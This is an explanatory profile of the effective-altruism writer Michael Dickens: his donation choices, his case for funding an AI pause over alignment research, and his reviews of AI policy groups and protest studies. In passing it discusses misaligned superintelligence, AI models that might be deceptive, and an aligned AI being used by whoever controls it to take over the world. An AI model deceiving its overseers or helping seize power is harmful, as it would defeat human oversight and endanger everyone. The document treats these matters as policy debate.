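# Michael Dickens on AI safety funding, pause advocacy and Anthropic

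## Who is Michael Dickens, and how did he come to put AI risk first?

Michael Dickens is an independent researcher and blogger in effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to find the donations and careers that do the most good. He says he has no expertise in AI. Since 2024 he has argued that donors who fear human extinction from AI should fund campaigns to halt its development ahead of research into making it safe. He also argues that they should distrust AI companies, including Anthropic.

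Dickens used to work as a software developer at Affirm, a consumer-lending company. An earlier version of his profile on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, lists investing strategy for altruists as his main subject. AI came up indirectly in that work. In 2021 he asked how forecasts of AI's arrival should affect whether to give now or later, and in 2022 he argued that philanthropists probably shouldn't hold investments designed to pay off if AI advances quickly. In the autumn of 2026 he published a new post almost every week on his own site, Philosophical Multicore, on subjects from campaign spending limits to a population ethics quiz that 582 people took.

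Several terms come up often in his writing. Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the future's potential value. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. The main fear is a misaligned superintelligence, an AI that is far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task and pursues goals its developers didn't intend. An AI pause is a halt, enforced by governments and ideally global, to the development of more capable frontier AI until someone can show that it is safe. Neglectedness is how little money or work a problem receives; other things equal, an extra dollar does more good on a more neglected problem. A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim being true, and Dickens attaches one to many of his claims.

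### Animals, the far future and a first look at AI

In *My Cause Selection*, Dickens (2015) describes himself as a hedonistic utilitarian, meaning he thinks pleasant experiences are good and painful ones are bad, no matter who has them. He had once supported global poverty charities and then animal charities. Conversations with the researcher Carl Shulman and others persuaded him to take seriously the idea that almost all the value at stake lies in the far future. By September 2015, he ranked global catastrophic risks first among causes, and AI first among those risks.

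But Dickens worried that AI safety work could be bad for animals. An AI that does what its makers intend will carry their values, and most people give animals little weight, so such an AI might fill the universe with wild-animal suffering. He thought this less likely than not, but it affected his choice of charity. He had doubts about the Future of Life Institute because some of the projects it funded tried to infer human values for an AI to follow. He preferred the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose director, Nate Soares, had told him that encoding current human values would be a bad idea. He also looked up what most of MIRI's other full-time staff had said about animals.

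*Is Preventing Human Extinction Good?*, one of two companion essays, asked whether humanity's survival is good once all other beings count. Dickens concluded that it probably is, and that it is good in expectation. The other essay, *On Values Spreading*, asked whether persuading people to care about animals is better than preventing extinction. He weakly favoured preventing extinction, because human values seemed to be improving anyway, a surviving civilisation has time to correct its mistakes, and people with very different values can all agree on survival. But if a superintelligent AI were about to lock in a set of values permanently, he thought it would become urgent to make sure those values included concern for animals.

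In the end he picked Raising for Effective Giving, which raised money from poker players for MIRI and animal charities. He calculated that every $10 it spent brought in donations worth about $16 if MIRI was the best charity, and about $15 if Animal Charity Evaluators was. Since the donations were worth more than $10 either way, he didn't have to decide which charity was best.

### A spreadsheet reverses the order

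The following May he tried to settle it with numbers. The model that Dickens (2016), in *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection*, published starts from a prior, a distribution of how much good interventions tend to do before anyone examines a particular one. The unit is the direct benefit of GiveDirectly, a charity that hands cash to poor households. For each intervention he then estimated the good done per dollar, with an 80% interval around each input. Bayes' theorem combines prior and estimate, and the money goes wherever the resulting expected value is highest:

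E[U | M = m] = ∫ u · p(u | m) du

U is the intervention's true value and M is the estimate of it. Both distributions are log-normal, so errors are multiplicative, and an estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

This heavily discounts uncertain estimates. In one of the settings Dickens used, the prior is centred on 1 unit with a spread of half an order of magnitude. An estimate of a million units with that same spread then shrinks to a central value of about 1,000. An estimate of a hundred million units, with a spread of one and a half orders of magnitude, shrinks to about 6.

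The raw estimate for AI safety was about 100 times the one for animal advocacy, but it was also far less certain, partly because nobody knew how much work it would take to prevent an unfriendly AI, so the adjustment reduced it more. After the adjustment, animal advocacy came out at about 20,000 times GiveDirectly's direct effects and AI safety research at about 10,000. Most of the estimated value of animal advocacy also lay in the far future, since people who care about animals now might make a later civilisation kinder to all sentient beings. A third option, persuading AI researchers to care about animals, scored 100,000 until Dickens found an arithmetic error in June. The corrected score was a little below that of AI safety research.

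A factor of two is small in a model like this, and Dickens showed how easily the result could reverse. If animal advocacy does nothing to bring about a future full of engineered happiness, AI safety looks about three times as good as the animal charity he compared it with. In the comments, Shulman questioned the model's inputs. He called the 30% chance of factory farming in the far future "bizarrely high", given that an advanced civilisation could produce the same food far more cheaply without animals. He also asked why someone deliberately making the worst possible world should be a fifth as likely as someone deliberately making the best. Dickens agreed with most of this and cut the fifth to a fiftieth, but he wouldn't accept near-certainty about what beings a thousand years from now will be made of. Lower odds of factory farming in the far future weaken the case for animal advocacy and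 make human survival look better, so that correction, at least, favours AI safety.

He followed the model anyway, reasoning that it would be silly to build one and then ignore it. In *Where I Am Donating in 2016* (2016), he chose the Good Food Institute, which supports alternatives to animal products. He admitted in the same post that the model had an embarrassing flaw. It rated the institute above vegetarian advocacy in the short run but below it in the long run, although the long-run effects were supposed to follow from the short-run ones. His defence was that "not using quantitative models is even dumber".

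### The turn of November 2024

He later donated to global priorities research, academic work on which problems matter most, partly so that other people would do that thinking. He wrote that by November 2024 he hadn't thought seriously about where to donate for a while. He now prioritized existential risk over other causes, and AI over other existential risks. He was 95% confident that engineered pandemics are considerably less likely than AI to cause extinction, and 85% confident that nuclear war is also less likely than AI to do so.

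Dickens had worried about existential risk for more than a decade but had never donated directly to reduce it. He said this was because he disliked the cause. Animals suffer today on such a scale that working on anything else felt irresponsible to him, and people who talked about "human extinction" often seemed to forget every other species. His estimate of the danger from AI had barely changed, but the danger had come to feel more visceral, and he now thought unaligned AI was the most likely cause of his own death.

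This seems a bit hard on his earlier self. He had a reasoned case for hedging in 2015 and for animals in 2016, so emotion can't fully explain his choices, though it may have determined which arguments he went back to check. He had also changed how he used models. In 2016 he changed his ranking because of a spreadsheet's results. In 2024 he chose AI policy first and built a model afterwards, and he said he would have changed the model if its results had contradicted his choice. He would have given up his view only if no reasonable inputs could support it.

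Dickens was 95% confident that work on the long-term future of animals and other non-humans is important, and 99% confident that it is far more neglected than x-risk. Yet he gave 75% to the claim that, at equal funding, an extra dollar does more good against x-risk, because he thought a friendly AI would probably turn out fine for non-humans. At the funding levels of the time, he still gave 65% to the claim that an extra dollar does more good against x-risk. That drop is small given how neglected he thought the non-human work was, and it makes sense only if extra money becomes less effective slowly as a field grows, which he said he believed. He added that some of the most promising x-risk work was also short of money.

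### The 80/20 argument

A year later, in *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Dickens (2025) kept his overall ranking mostly unchanged, but he had become more concerned about making advanced AI go well for animals and other non-human beings (AI-for-animals). He called this a return to his position of roughly 2015 to 2020. The research group Rethink Priorities had asked him to cover the subject in a report. He didn't want to at first, but a simple argument changed his mind.

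Dickens supposed that an AI aligned to humans has an 80% chance of being good for animals, which leaves a 20% chance of a bad outcome. AI-for-animals gets much less than 20% as much funding as AI safety. He reasoned that if cost-effectiveness "maybe scales with the inverse of the amount invested", an extra dollar does more good in AI-for-animals.

The 80% is a supposition, and others would put it much lower. Simon, a biologist writing on the EA Forum, thinks there is about a 30% chance that AI that goes well for humans will also go well for animals, especially wild ones. He expects such an AI to learn the values of an average person today, who tolerates a great deal of suffering on farms, and he thinks those values could then be locked in. The essay *Which is better for sentient beings* argues that the answer depends on how the AI's values are chosen. An AI that acted on what people would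 want after long reflection would very likely include all sentient beings in its concern, while an AI with fixed values picked by its creators would probably give humans far too much weight.

The inverse scaling matters more. It assumes that every doubling of a field's budget buys the same amount of progress, so the value of the next dollar is the size of the problem divided by the money already there. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* puts Dickens's P(doom), his probability that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe, "in the realm of 50%". Out of 100 futures, about 50 end in catastrophe, and a fifth of the other 50, or 10, go well for people and badly for animals. If the two kinds of bad future are equally bad, the animal problem is a fifth the size of the AI safety problem, and the next dollar does more good in AI-for-animals whenever that field's budget is below a fifth of AI safety's.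 So his 20% threshold is right for someone with his P(doom). For someone at 90%, it drops to about 2%. If P(doom) is 50% but Simon's 30% replaces the 80%, it rises to 70%.

Returns to additional money may also diminish more slowly than that. If the value of the next dollar falls with the square root of the budget, the threshold drops from 20% to 4%. If it falls with the fourth root, the threshold is under 0.2%. The 2024 ranking depends on returns diminishing slowly, while the 2025 argument depends on them diminishing fast, and Dickens offers no data for either.

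The inverse rule also breaks down for very small fields. Taken literally, it implies a very large return on the second dollar given to any cause that has received one, even if there is nothing worth funding. *The future will be weirder than that*, an essay to which Dickens wrote a sequel in August 2026, makes a related complaint about a list of grant ideas for animal advocates. AI literacy workshops, for instance, become pointless once AI surpasses the people attending them. The funding gap may also involve some double counting. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* describes an AI safety community full of people who have done significant animal welfare work. If that's right, people who care about animal welfare already control some of the money counted as AI safety funding.

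Dickens didn't act on the argument himself. He still planned to give only to x-risk work, because he thought the interventions he liked there were also highly neglected, "perhaps even more so". This reason fits his earlier argument in *Evaluation frameworks* (Dickens 2016) that neglectedness helps in comparing broad causes but works poorly for choosing between interventions within them. It also removes most of the support for using the 80/20 argument to decide where to donate. His other reason was that a successful pause would also allow more time for work on animals.

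### Digital minds

Digital minds are AI systems or simulated beings that might have experiences, and Dickens has treated them as morally important from the start. His 2015 list of beings whose pleasure and pain matter includes "computer simulations of sentient beings". In his 2016 model, he gave a 30% chance to a future of human-like minds running on computers and rated their lives about as good as a wealthy person's today. Shulman thought that rating was far too low for beings free of hunger and disease. By 2025, Dickens listed AI welfare among the large problems that would remain even if alignment were solved. He has also wondered on the EA Forum whether, if language models have welfare at all, the curt way they instruct their own sub-agents hints at how they like to be spoken to.

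In 2026 he wrote repeatedly about whose interests get left out. In *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, Dickens (2026) considers a future in which everyone has a personal AI to defend their interests. He heads one of his two objections "Liberalism only protects those inside it"; a chicken, for example, would have no such AI.

In November 2026 he published *An ASI that's bad for animal welfare is probably bad for humans, too*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. This claim is compatible with the 80/20 argument. On the 2025 numbers, and assuming that a misaligned AI is also bad for animals, 60 futures in 100 go badly for animals, and 50 of those also go badly for people. The other 10 go badly only for animals, and AI-for-animals work aims to prevent them. If an AI that disregards animals also tends to disregard people, there should be fewer than 10 such futures.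 That would weaken the case for funding AI-for-animals separately and give people who care only about humans a reason to watch how AI treats animals.

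## Why does he favour a pause over alignment research?

Dickens's case starts from pessimism about alignment. In November 2024 he wrote that for about a decade he had weakly believed researchers weren't on pace to solve it before AI matched people across the board. He had hoped that enough people would take up technical research as the danger became more apparent, but by 2024 he thought they clearly wouldn't. The remaining hopes were that AI that capable might be much harder to build than it looks, or that alignment might turn out to be really easy for some unforeseen reason, and a donation can't make either more likely.

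Experts also disagree about what alignment will take. Some think "prosaic" methods will work, meaning methods for AI built along current lines. The term goes back to the researcher Paul Christiano, who defined prosaic AI as AI that reveals no fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence (quoted in Morgan S, *Prosaic AI alignment*, 2026). Others think the field needs new paradigms, and Dickens leaned towards this view, with a credence of 70%.

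Dickens used to be even more pessimistic about policy than about alignment research, but by 2024 he was 80% confident that policy was the more promising approach. Worry about extinction from AI had become fairly mainstream, and SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced models, had won wide support before the governor vetoed it. He had also stopped deferring to people with better social skills about which policy groups to back. Polls showed that the public responded much better to talk of extinction than those people had predicted.

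### A donation as a vote

Dickens compared research with policy by likening a donation to a vote. A vote changes an election only if it breaks a tie, so it is worth a lot in a close race and almost nothing in a landslide. Similarly, if solving alignment takes a certain amount of money, an extra dollar matters only if it brings total spending up to that amount. His median guesses were that alignment would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend $1 billion. These figures are so far apart that research money gets its value from his being very unsure of both, which leaves some chance that an extra dollar would make the difference.

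An illustration, which is not his, shows how much the uncertainty matters. Hold spending at $1 billion and measure the gap between cost and spending in powers of ten. The median gap is then 2. Suppose the gap follows a normal distribution centred on 2. Spending is sufficient whenever the gap falls below zero, and the chance that a donation d tips the outcome is roughly

P(tip) ≈ f(0) · log₁₀(1 + d/S)

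where f(0) is the height of the distribution at zero and S is existing spending. For a donation of $1 million:

| Standard deviation of the gap | Chance that spending suffices | Chance that the $1 million tips the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | about 9% | about 1 in 21,000 |
| 0.5 | about 3 in 100,000 | about 1 in 8.6 million |

The median guesses are the same in both rows, but the donation is roughly 400 times likelier to matter in the first.

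In Dickens's model, policy was about 3 times as cost-effective as research with his own inputs, and over 1,000 times with somewhat more pessimistic ones. Research was more cost-effective if alignment had close to even odds of success without government action. He called the numbers made up, and he had already chosen policy when he built the model.

The very large ratios seem to require an estimate of alignment's cost that is confident as well as pessimistic. In the illustration, raising the ratio from 3 to 1,000 while keeping the wide spread would mean raising the median cost of alignment from $100 billion to about $300 trillion. Narrowing the spread would easily produce the same ratio, but Dickens says he has no expertise in AI, so he has little basis for a narrow spread. The threefold figure is therefore the one to take from the model, and it is a small difference between two guesses. The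 voting logic also applies to policy, where a donation matters only if the campaign for regulation is close to succeeding.

### China, overhang, delay and overreach

Dickens thought the strongest objection to a pause was that China, or some less careful company, would carry on, but he was 90% confident that this objection was wrong. He wrote that treaties had restrained nuclear arms races reasonably well, and that China was behind the US and seemed less interested in a race. He also argued that who builds superintelligence first matters only in a narrow scenario, where alignment is easy and the AI's makers can use it to take over the world. In his view, if alignment is hard, everyone dies whoever builds it, and a fully aligned AI would refuse to help with a takeover.

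Part of this argument is weak. China's lag is a reason for the US not to speed up, but a country that stops alone uses up its lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead, and so probably requires an international deal. Lifland would have the US pause at once to buy time and show China that it is serious, then negotiate. If China were determined to race, Lifland would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing. Dickens's 2024 argument has no such fallback, so it depends heavily on the treaty.

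The "narrow scenario" has also become a problem for him. By 2026 he expected that, on the current trajectory, a small group of company or government leaders would gain dictatorial control over advanced AI. If he is right, it matters a good deal which group gains control first.

A second objection concerns hardware overhang. If chips keep improving during a pause, AI could leap forward when the pause ends, leaving people no time to prepare. Dickens replied that a pause would reduce demand for AI chips and so slow their development. He added that if companies took the objection seriously, they should stop looking for better algorithms, and that a report by the research group AI Impacts found no case of the feared pattern in other industries. These are fair points, but existing chips would remain even if hardware development slowed. He also called OpenAI's Sam Altman disingenuous for raising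 overhang while seeking money for more hardware. He may be right, but Altman's motives don't affect whether the leap would happen.

Dickens thought it was simple to weigh delay against the risk of extinction, because getting AI sooner benefits only people alive now, while extinction also harms every later generation. He concluded that rushing makes sense only for someone who has a very low P(doom), such as below 0.1%, or who gives future people minimal weight. This is his best reply, but a delay has to be weighed against the amount of risk it removes, which may be much less than the whole of P(doom).

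He was 95% confident that slowing AI wouldn't require authoritarian government. A few firms make the important chips, and he thought it would be enough to control the chips as strictly as pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine whose sale is restricted. Even collecting chips from individuals wouldn't require authoritarian government, he argued, since Australia had made its citizens hand in guns and remained a free society. But he later warned in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026) that once AI can do the work of a team of researchers, someone in a garage might be able to advance it in secret. Rules on chip sales wouldn't catch that person, so a government would have to watch people much more closely to do so.

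Dickens was more concerned that governments might never lift the rules, even after someone had solved alignment. His example was nuclear power, which the US nearly stopped developing in the 1990s because of onerous regulation, though a new plant had opened the year before he wrote. He doubted that a ban could last something like a thousand years after people learned how to build friendly AI. That still leaves room for decades of unnecessary delay, which the nuclear example suggests are quite possible. Dickens thought the risk was worth taking.

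### Why a moratorium, and why now

Dickens objects to the milder regulation that many people prefer to a halt, arguing that nobody knows how to write safety rules that would prevent extinction. The ideal law would allow aligned AI and ban unaligned AI, but the less anyone knows about alignment, the less likely a carefully drafted law is to separate the two. He also thought waiting for better drafting was dangerous. He wrote that the wait wouldn't be worth it if it raised P(doom) by even one percentage point, because economically stifling rules are less than 1% as bad as extinction.

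Yet he counts work on softer rules among the best things anyone can do. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, he reasons that he could be wrong about whether such rules would be enough, that some are fairly easy to pass, and that some would make a later halt easier. Whistleblower protections can expose dangerous behaviour and raise public concern, and monitoring large computing facilities helps governments shut systems down if they need to. He wants global regulation and admits he has no idea how to get it, but he thinks a treaty would be easier to reach if the US, China and the EU already had their own rules.

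Other supporters of a pause would wait until AI reaches human level, when it could help with safety research. Dickens, who defines human-level AI as AI that does most jobs at least as well as skilled people, thinks a pause would be harder to achieve by then. Such AI would be so valuable that companies would lobby fiercely to keep going. It would also speed up capabilities work, probably more than safety work, because AI tends to do best at tasks with easily measured results. And it might change society so much that earlier plans no longer fit.

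As a counterpoint, he says that the public already dislikes AI, and that if it starts taking people's jobs, their anger might outweigh the money. He hopes it will, but doesn't want to wait for that. In a footnote, he concedes that pausing "as soon as possible" may mean pausing at human-level AI, because a pause may not be politically possible sooner.

### The least bad plan

By late 2025 Dickens agreed with critics who call a pause infeasible. "I don't think it's going to work," he wrote in *Where I Am Donating in 2025*. But he didn't expect moderate regulation or alignment research to work either. He called pause advocacy the least bad plan, mostly because he thought people overestimate the other plans, and partly because he thought they underestimate a pause's chances. He admitted he had no strong argument for this.

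Dickens puts his P(doom) at about 50%. He attributes a figure of more than 95% to MIRI, the institute he had favoured in 2015, which now campaigns to shut down frontier development. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving also gives about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Dickens thinks MIRI's policy makes sense even at 40%, because people wrongly treat any probability below half as zero. He also said that nobody had done a great job of explaining why a pause is the best move for someone less certain of doom than MIRI, and that he wasn't sure how to do it himself.

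This fits awkwardly with his 2024 model. If survival has about even odds and a pause probably won't happen, most of the chance of survival must come from AI that turns out safe, or arrives late, without government action. But the model favours research over policy when the odds of solving alignment without the government are near even. Dickens expects that if people survive, it will be through luck, which could mean that alignment is either easy or close to impossible. The odds might then be even, but extra research money would rarely change the outcome. The case for policy depends on something like this being true.

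Dickens (2026) argues in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose* that solving alignment on the present course would be luck. He puts the chance of extinction on that course at 25% or more. He says a civilisation that meant to solve the problem would work to the standards of the Apollo programme or of cryptography. Instead, capabilities research gets about 100 times as much investment as alignment, and companies lobby against substantive regulation and drop voluntary commitments when progress is fast. He also criticises treating a lack of evidence that a model is deceptive as proof that it is safe. In his view, companies' plans to have AI solve alignment show that human-led work has failed.

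People inside the companies share some of the worry. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for an audience within Anthropic, evhub (2025) is very worried about future models but considers most current ones "pretty well aligned". That view of current models counts against Dickens's 2024 remark that nobody could achieve more than a superficial imitation of alignment even in existing models, but it does little to weaken his main claim, which is about superintelligence.

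Halberstadt (2026), who also wants a pause, may have the best answer to Dickens's pessimism. In *Why I support prosaic alignment*, Halberstadt doubts that current methods will carry over to a superintelligence that has improved itself. But AI aligned only by those methods has proved the Riemann hypothesis without doing much harm. Halberstadt thinks that if people survive without a slowdown, it will almost certainly be because someone asked a descendant of today's models to solve alignment and it did a decent job, so current methods only have to keep AI trustworthy until then.

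The two differ in whether anyone could check the answer. A computer can verify a mathematical proof line by line. A proposed solution to alignment may contain mathematics, but people would still have to judge whether its assumptions describe a real AI. Dickens expects AI to lag at this kind of hard-to-measure work. Halberstadt wants researchers to break alignment down into concrete mathematical problems. If they can, Dickens's 2024 guess of $100 billion could be far too high.

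### Problems that alignment leaves behind

Dickens's essay *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* (2026) argues that a pause would be justified even if alignment were easy. By "post-alignment problems" he means the other existential problems that AI may bring. These include misuse, coups carried out with AI, permanent mass unemployment, the welfare of animals and AI systems, gradual disempowerment (people slowly losing their influence over society to machines), and moral error (the chance that people build a future on mistaken values).

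He then argues that a single unsolved problem could make the future catastrophically bad, which makes working on the problems one at a time less promising. For illustration, if there were eight independent problems, each with a 90% chance of being solved, the chance of solving all eight would be 43%. Completely solving one of them would raise that to only 48%. A pause gives people more time to work on all of these problems, as well as on alignment.

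Dickens argues against building an aligned superintelligence first and leaving it to solve the other problems. Such an AI would either have its values locked in for good or be corrigible, meaning that it obeys whoever controls it and lets them change its goals. If its values are locked in, its makers must settle the relevant questions of moral philosophy beforehand. If it is corrigible, people could take their time and work out what is good with its help, but the first person to control it could use it to take over the world. Giving everyone access would let bad actors do enormous harm. He concludes that before anyone builds superintelligence, people must at least solve misuse and the concentration of power, and find a way to avoid locking in values without making either of those problems worse.

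One commenter, who also supports a pause, called this a false dichotomy. The commenter argued that an AI could refuse to help with power grabs and still let its values change through a legitimate process that many parties had approved, which would make it corrigible to society as a whole but not to any individual or small group. Dickens replied that even one permanent value needs a robust understanding of its consequences, because nobody could ever correct it, and that nobody knows how to build in a rule against power grabs while leaving everything else open. He is right about the difficulty, but the commenter's proposal is still a third option, though an unsolved one. His essay says that some middle ground might exist, though it looks "very far off".

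Another commenter argued that alignment would turn every philosophical problem on Dickens's list into a political one. An AI that fully shared someone's values would treat animals, workers and other AI systems as that person would want on reflection, so people would only have to struggle over whose values go in, as in a very high-stakes election. Dickens granted that he had missed this, and that a good person with absolute power would be an answer to every problem on his list. But he gave "basically zero chance" to a good person winning such a struggle, because power-hungry people would win it. His confidence seems excessive, but time would still be needed even if the commenter is right, and the commenter agreed that the politics might be hard enough to require a pause.

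The dilemma also applies to a more modest picture of aligned AI. In October 2026 Dickens published a post on Philosophical Multicore called *How is "prosaic aligned AI" supposed to work?*, which opens with a vision of an aligned AI totally restructuring the accessible universe. "Prosaic" probably describes a tamer future than that and has little to do with Christiano's sense of the word. By the logic of the dilemma, a superintelligence that leaves the world much as it is must either permanently value restraint or answer to people who keep choosing it.

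Dickens expects a pause to be easier than solving the whole list of problems in a short time, and he complains that research agendas on these problems hardly ever mention a pause, even to reject it. He doesn't claim that pause advocacy is certainly the best use of money on them. He says that if AI-enabled tyranny were the only problem left, it might be better to work on that directly. His comparison is plausible if the list is long and time is short, but it also depends on people using the extra time well and on the pause lasting long enough.

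### Ending a pause too early

In September 2026 he cast doubt on that last assumption in an essay concluding that a pause will probably end too soon, and everyone will die. Introducing the essay on Philosophical Multicore, he said that until a few months before, he had held a simplified model with two possible outcomes, one of which was that AI developers race ahead with fatal results. The essay adds a third, in which governments do stop AI but everyone dies later.

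Critics of a pause have often feared that it would last too long. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that meeting the conditions for restarting might take decades, perhaps centuries. Unused computing power would build up in the meantime, and a society that expected this to cause a sudden jump in capabilities might keep extending the ban. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk of an indefinite pause. Grace compares refusing to stop AI for fear of never restarting to someone on fire refusing water for fear of never getting warm again. Dickens's title puts him on Grace's side. His July arguments about money and lobbying suggest why, since the same pressures that make it hard to begin a pause would also push governments to end one.

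Supporters have proposed conditions for ending a pause. The campaign group PauseAI, in *Mitigating pause failures*, wants it to last until there is broad agreement that people know how to develop frontier AI safely. *We're not ready* suggests ending it when developers can clearly advance by some amount with negligible catastrophic risk, then pausing again before they exceed that amount, a process that could take decades. Either condition can fail if the people applying it are too optimistic, and Dickens has accused AI companies of rewarding optimists and sidelining pessimists.

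His claim weakens the numerical case for policy. If the threefold advantage in his 2024 model depends on every successful pause lasting long enough, and only one in three does, the advantage disappears. His claim also makes alignment research more important to his own plan. A pause that ends with alignment unsolved only postpones the danger, so someone has to fund the research during the pause.

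## Which groups and tactics does he fund, and what is the evidence that they work?

Dickens gives his own money to the campaign for a pause. In 2024 he would have preferred to let an expert grantmaker choose the recipients, but most of those he found focused on technical research. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, had recommendations on AI policy, but its seven picks included his three least favourite organisations. So he listed every AI policy group he could find and reviewed 28 of them, spending one to two hours on each.

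### Reviewing 28 organisations

He looked for groups that were trying to prevent extinction and said so openly. To save time, he stopped looking into a group once he found a reason not to donate to it. As a rule of thumb, he also avoided groups that Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, had funded, because he was 80% confident that it had bad judgement on AI policy, not because he assumed its grantees had enough money. He thought the foundation preferred groups that behave "respectably" and play down extinction, and that it wouldn't fund any that work against AI companies.

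Dickens gave a lot of credit for concrete proposals. The Center for AI Policy had drafted a US law that would require buyers of $30,000 AI chips to fill in a one-page form, require permits for the most advanced systems, and let the government shut down a system that was going rogue. He called this a breath of fresh air. He was much harsher on the Center for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. One of its reports recommended that regulators have sufficient expertise, which nobody opposes, and he called the report mostly vacuous.

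Dickens rated the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in governments and think tanks, even lower. He looked at six highlighted pieces of its fellows' work on AI and judged three perhaps marginally useful for reducing existential risk, one irrelevant and two probably harmful. He put the probability that the world would be better off without the institute at 55%.

These verdicts depend heavily on what each group publishes. Dickens reasoned that a group with weak public reports probably does weak work in private too. That may often be true, but a think tank might also write bland reports to keep officials willing to talk to it. He considered this possibility and disliked the strategy anyway, but an outsider with an hour or two can't tell whether the strategy works.

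His five favourites were these:

| Rank in 2024 | Organisation | Main work | His reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI Safety and Governance Fund | Testing which messages about extinction risk persuade people | Cheap, and could improve everyone else's campaigns |
| 2 | PauseAI US | Protests, letters to Congress, some lobbying | Protests get almost no money, and most big AI companies are American |
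| 3 | Center for AI Policy | Lobbying for US legislation | Politically experienced staff, and a message that puts off large funders |
| 4 | Palisade Research | Showing policy-makers what AI can do in an attacker's hands | Short of money, and moving from building demonstrations to persuading people |
| 5 | MIRI | Campaigning to shut down frontier development | Leaders he trusts, though he expected less from addressing a general audience |

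He has friends at Palisade, and said he might have put it third if he hadn't been trying to resist that bias.

Dickens planned to give $40,000 that year: $30,000 to PauseAI US, $5,000 to its sister organisation PauseAI Global, and $5,000 to the AI Safety and Governance Fund. He ranked the fund first but planned to give it only $5,000 because it was tiny and he didn't want to supply too much of its budget. He gave PauseAI Global its money before he had done the reviews, when he thought the two PauseAI groups were still one organisation. He ended up giving the fund $10,000, according to his post *Where I Am Donating in 2025*. Dickens has also made much smaller gifts through Manifund, a site where projects pitch for money, including $451 towards stipends for PauseAI volunteers.

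### The 2025 choice

Dickens's September 2025 report for Rethink Priorities surveyed the field of AI safety, focusing on policy and advocacy against existential risk. He briefly weighed the pros and cons of a list of possible interventions and picked four. Two were policy and advocacy work on existential risk. The other two were campaigning to get AI companies to train language models to be friendlier to animals, and developing plans for animal welfare after AI transforms the economy. He concluded that policy and advocacy were much more neglected than technical research.

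That November he planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US and nothing more to the AI Safety and Governance Fund, because he was less sure about its new project, a chatbot that talks about extinction risk. He chose PauseAI US partly because he thought someone should be organising protests, and the only other American group doing so was Stop AI, whose methods he distrusts. He also thought someone should be running letter-writing campaigns on AI bills, and that nobody else was. His third reason was that PauseAI US is small and has no support from grantmakers. According to *thoughts on my relationship to ea and please donate to*, a fundraising appeal for the group, it had three staff and a projected budget of $440,000, and hoped to raise $1 million for 2026. His gift would cover about a month of the $440,000 budget.

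MIRI was a serious rival to PauseAI US for the donation. Dickens gave it a "stable preference bonus" because it had been among his favourites in both 2015 and 2024, so he expected to keep liking it. He also thought the launch of its 2025 book had gone better than he would have predicted. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, the grantmaker he trusts most, was matching donations to MIRI up to $1.3 million. If the match was real, $40,000 from Dickens would have brought MIRI $80,000, so he must have thought a dollar did at least twice as much good at PauseAI US as at MIRI. The choice is easier to defend if the fund would have given MIRI the money anyway.

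He didn't list protests among his favourite interventions. He prefers political advocacy in the abstract, but finds actual lobbying hard to judge because most of the information about whether it works comes from the lobbyists. Lobbying is also less neglected than protests. He reasonably discounts it for uncertainty, but this makes the availability of evidence part of his case for protests. In the same post he criticises policy researchers for the streetlight effect, the habit of studying what is easiest to study, and that criticism could apply to his own reasoning here.

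Most of his charitable money is in a donor-advised fund, which tax rules allow to pay charities but not political groups. Among the groups the fund can't pay, he tentatively preferred ControlAI, which campaigns for a pause in Britain and the US, because it was the most open about its work and the most focused on extinction. He was also considering donating to the congressional campaigns of Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, who had sponsored AI safety laws in California and New York. He thought those laws were far too weak to prevent extinction, and wondered how likely either man was to propose stronger ones.

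### What rain can show about protests

Dickens used to think that people mainly protest because it's fun and makes them feel useful. He also distrusts sociology, which he says has about the worst replication record of any field. When he first gave to the PauseAI groups, he had little more than a guess that protests work. He then reviewed the five strongest studies he could find, as he recalled in November 2025 on Philosophical Multicore, and became 90% confident that protests work in at least some settings.

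It is hard to measure what a protest does because big protests tend to happen where many people already agree with the protesters. If those places later vote the protesters' way, they might have done so anyway. Several studies get round this with the weather. They compare places that were equally likely to have rain on the day of a nationwide protest, some of which got it and some of which didn't. Rain keeps people at home but has nothing to do with their politics, so a later difference in opinion between the wet places and the dry ones probably comes from the difference in turnout:

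effect per extra protester = (support in dry towns − support in wet towns) / (turnout in dry towns − turnout in wet towns)

Suppose 1,000 people turn out in the average dry town and 600 in the average wet one, and support for the cause ends up 0.4 percentage points higher in the dry towns. Then the 400 extra protesters raised support by 0.4 points, or 0.1 points per hundred protesters. Dickens noted in 2024 that studies of several movements had found the protesters' positions slightly more popular where it stayed dry.

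The method is limited because neighbouring towns share the same storm, so fifty rainy towns may amount to only a handful of independent cases. It also assumes that rain affects opinion only through the protest, which fails if rain changes what else people do or watch that day. And because it compares larger and smaller protests for the same cause on the same day, it can't show how the cause would have fared without any protests.

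For a donor to PauseAI US, the size of the protests matters more than any of these. The good studies cover nationwide protests, and pause protests are small. Dickens looked for good evidence on small protests and couldn't find any. He suspects they help but is less confident about them.

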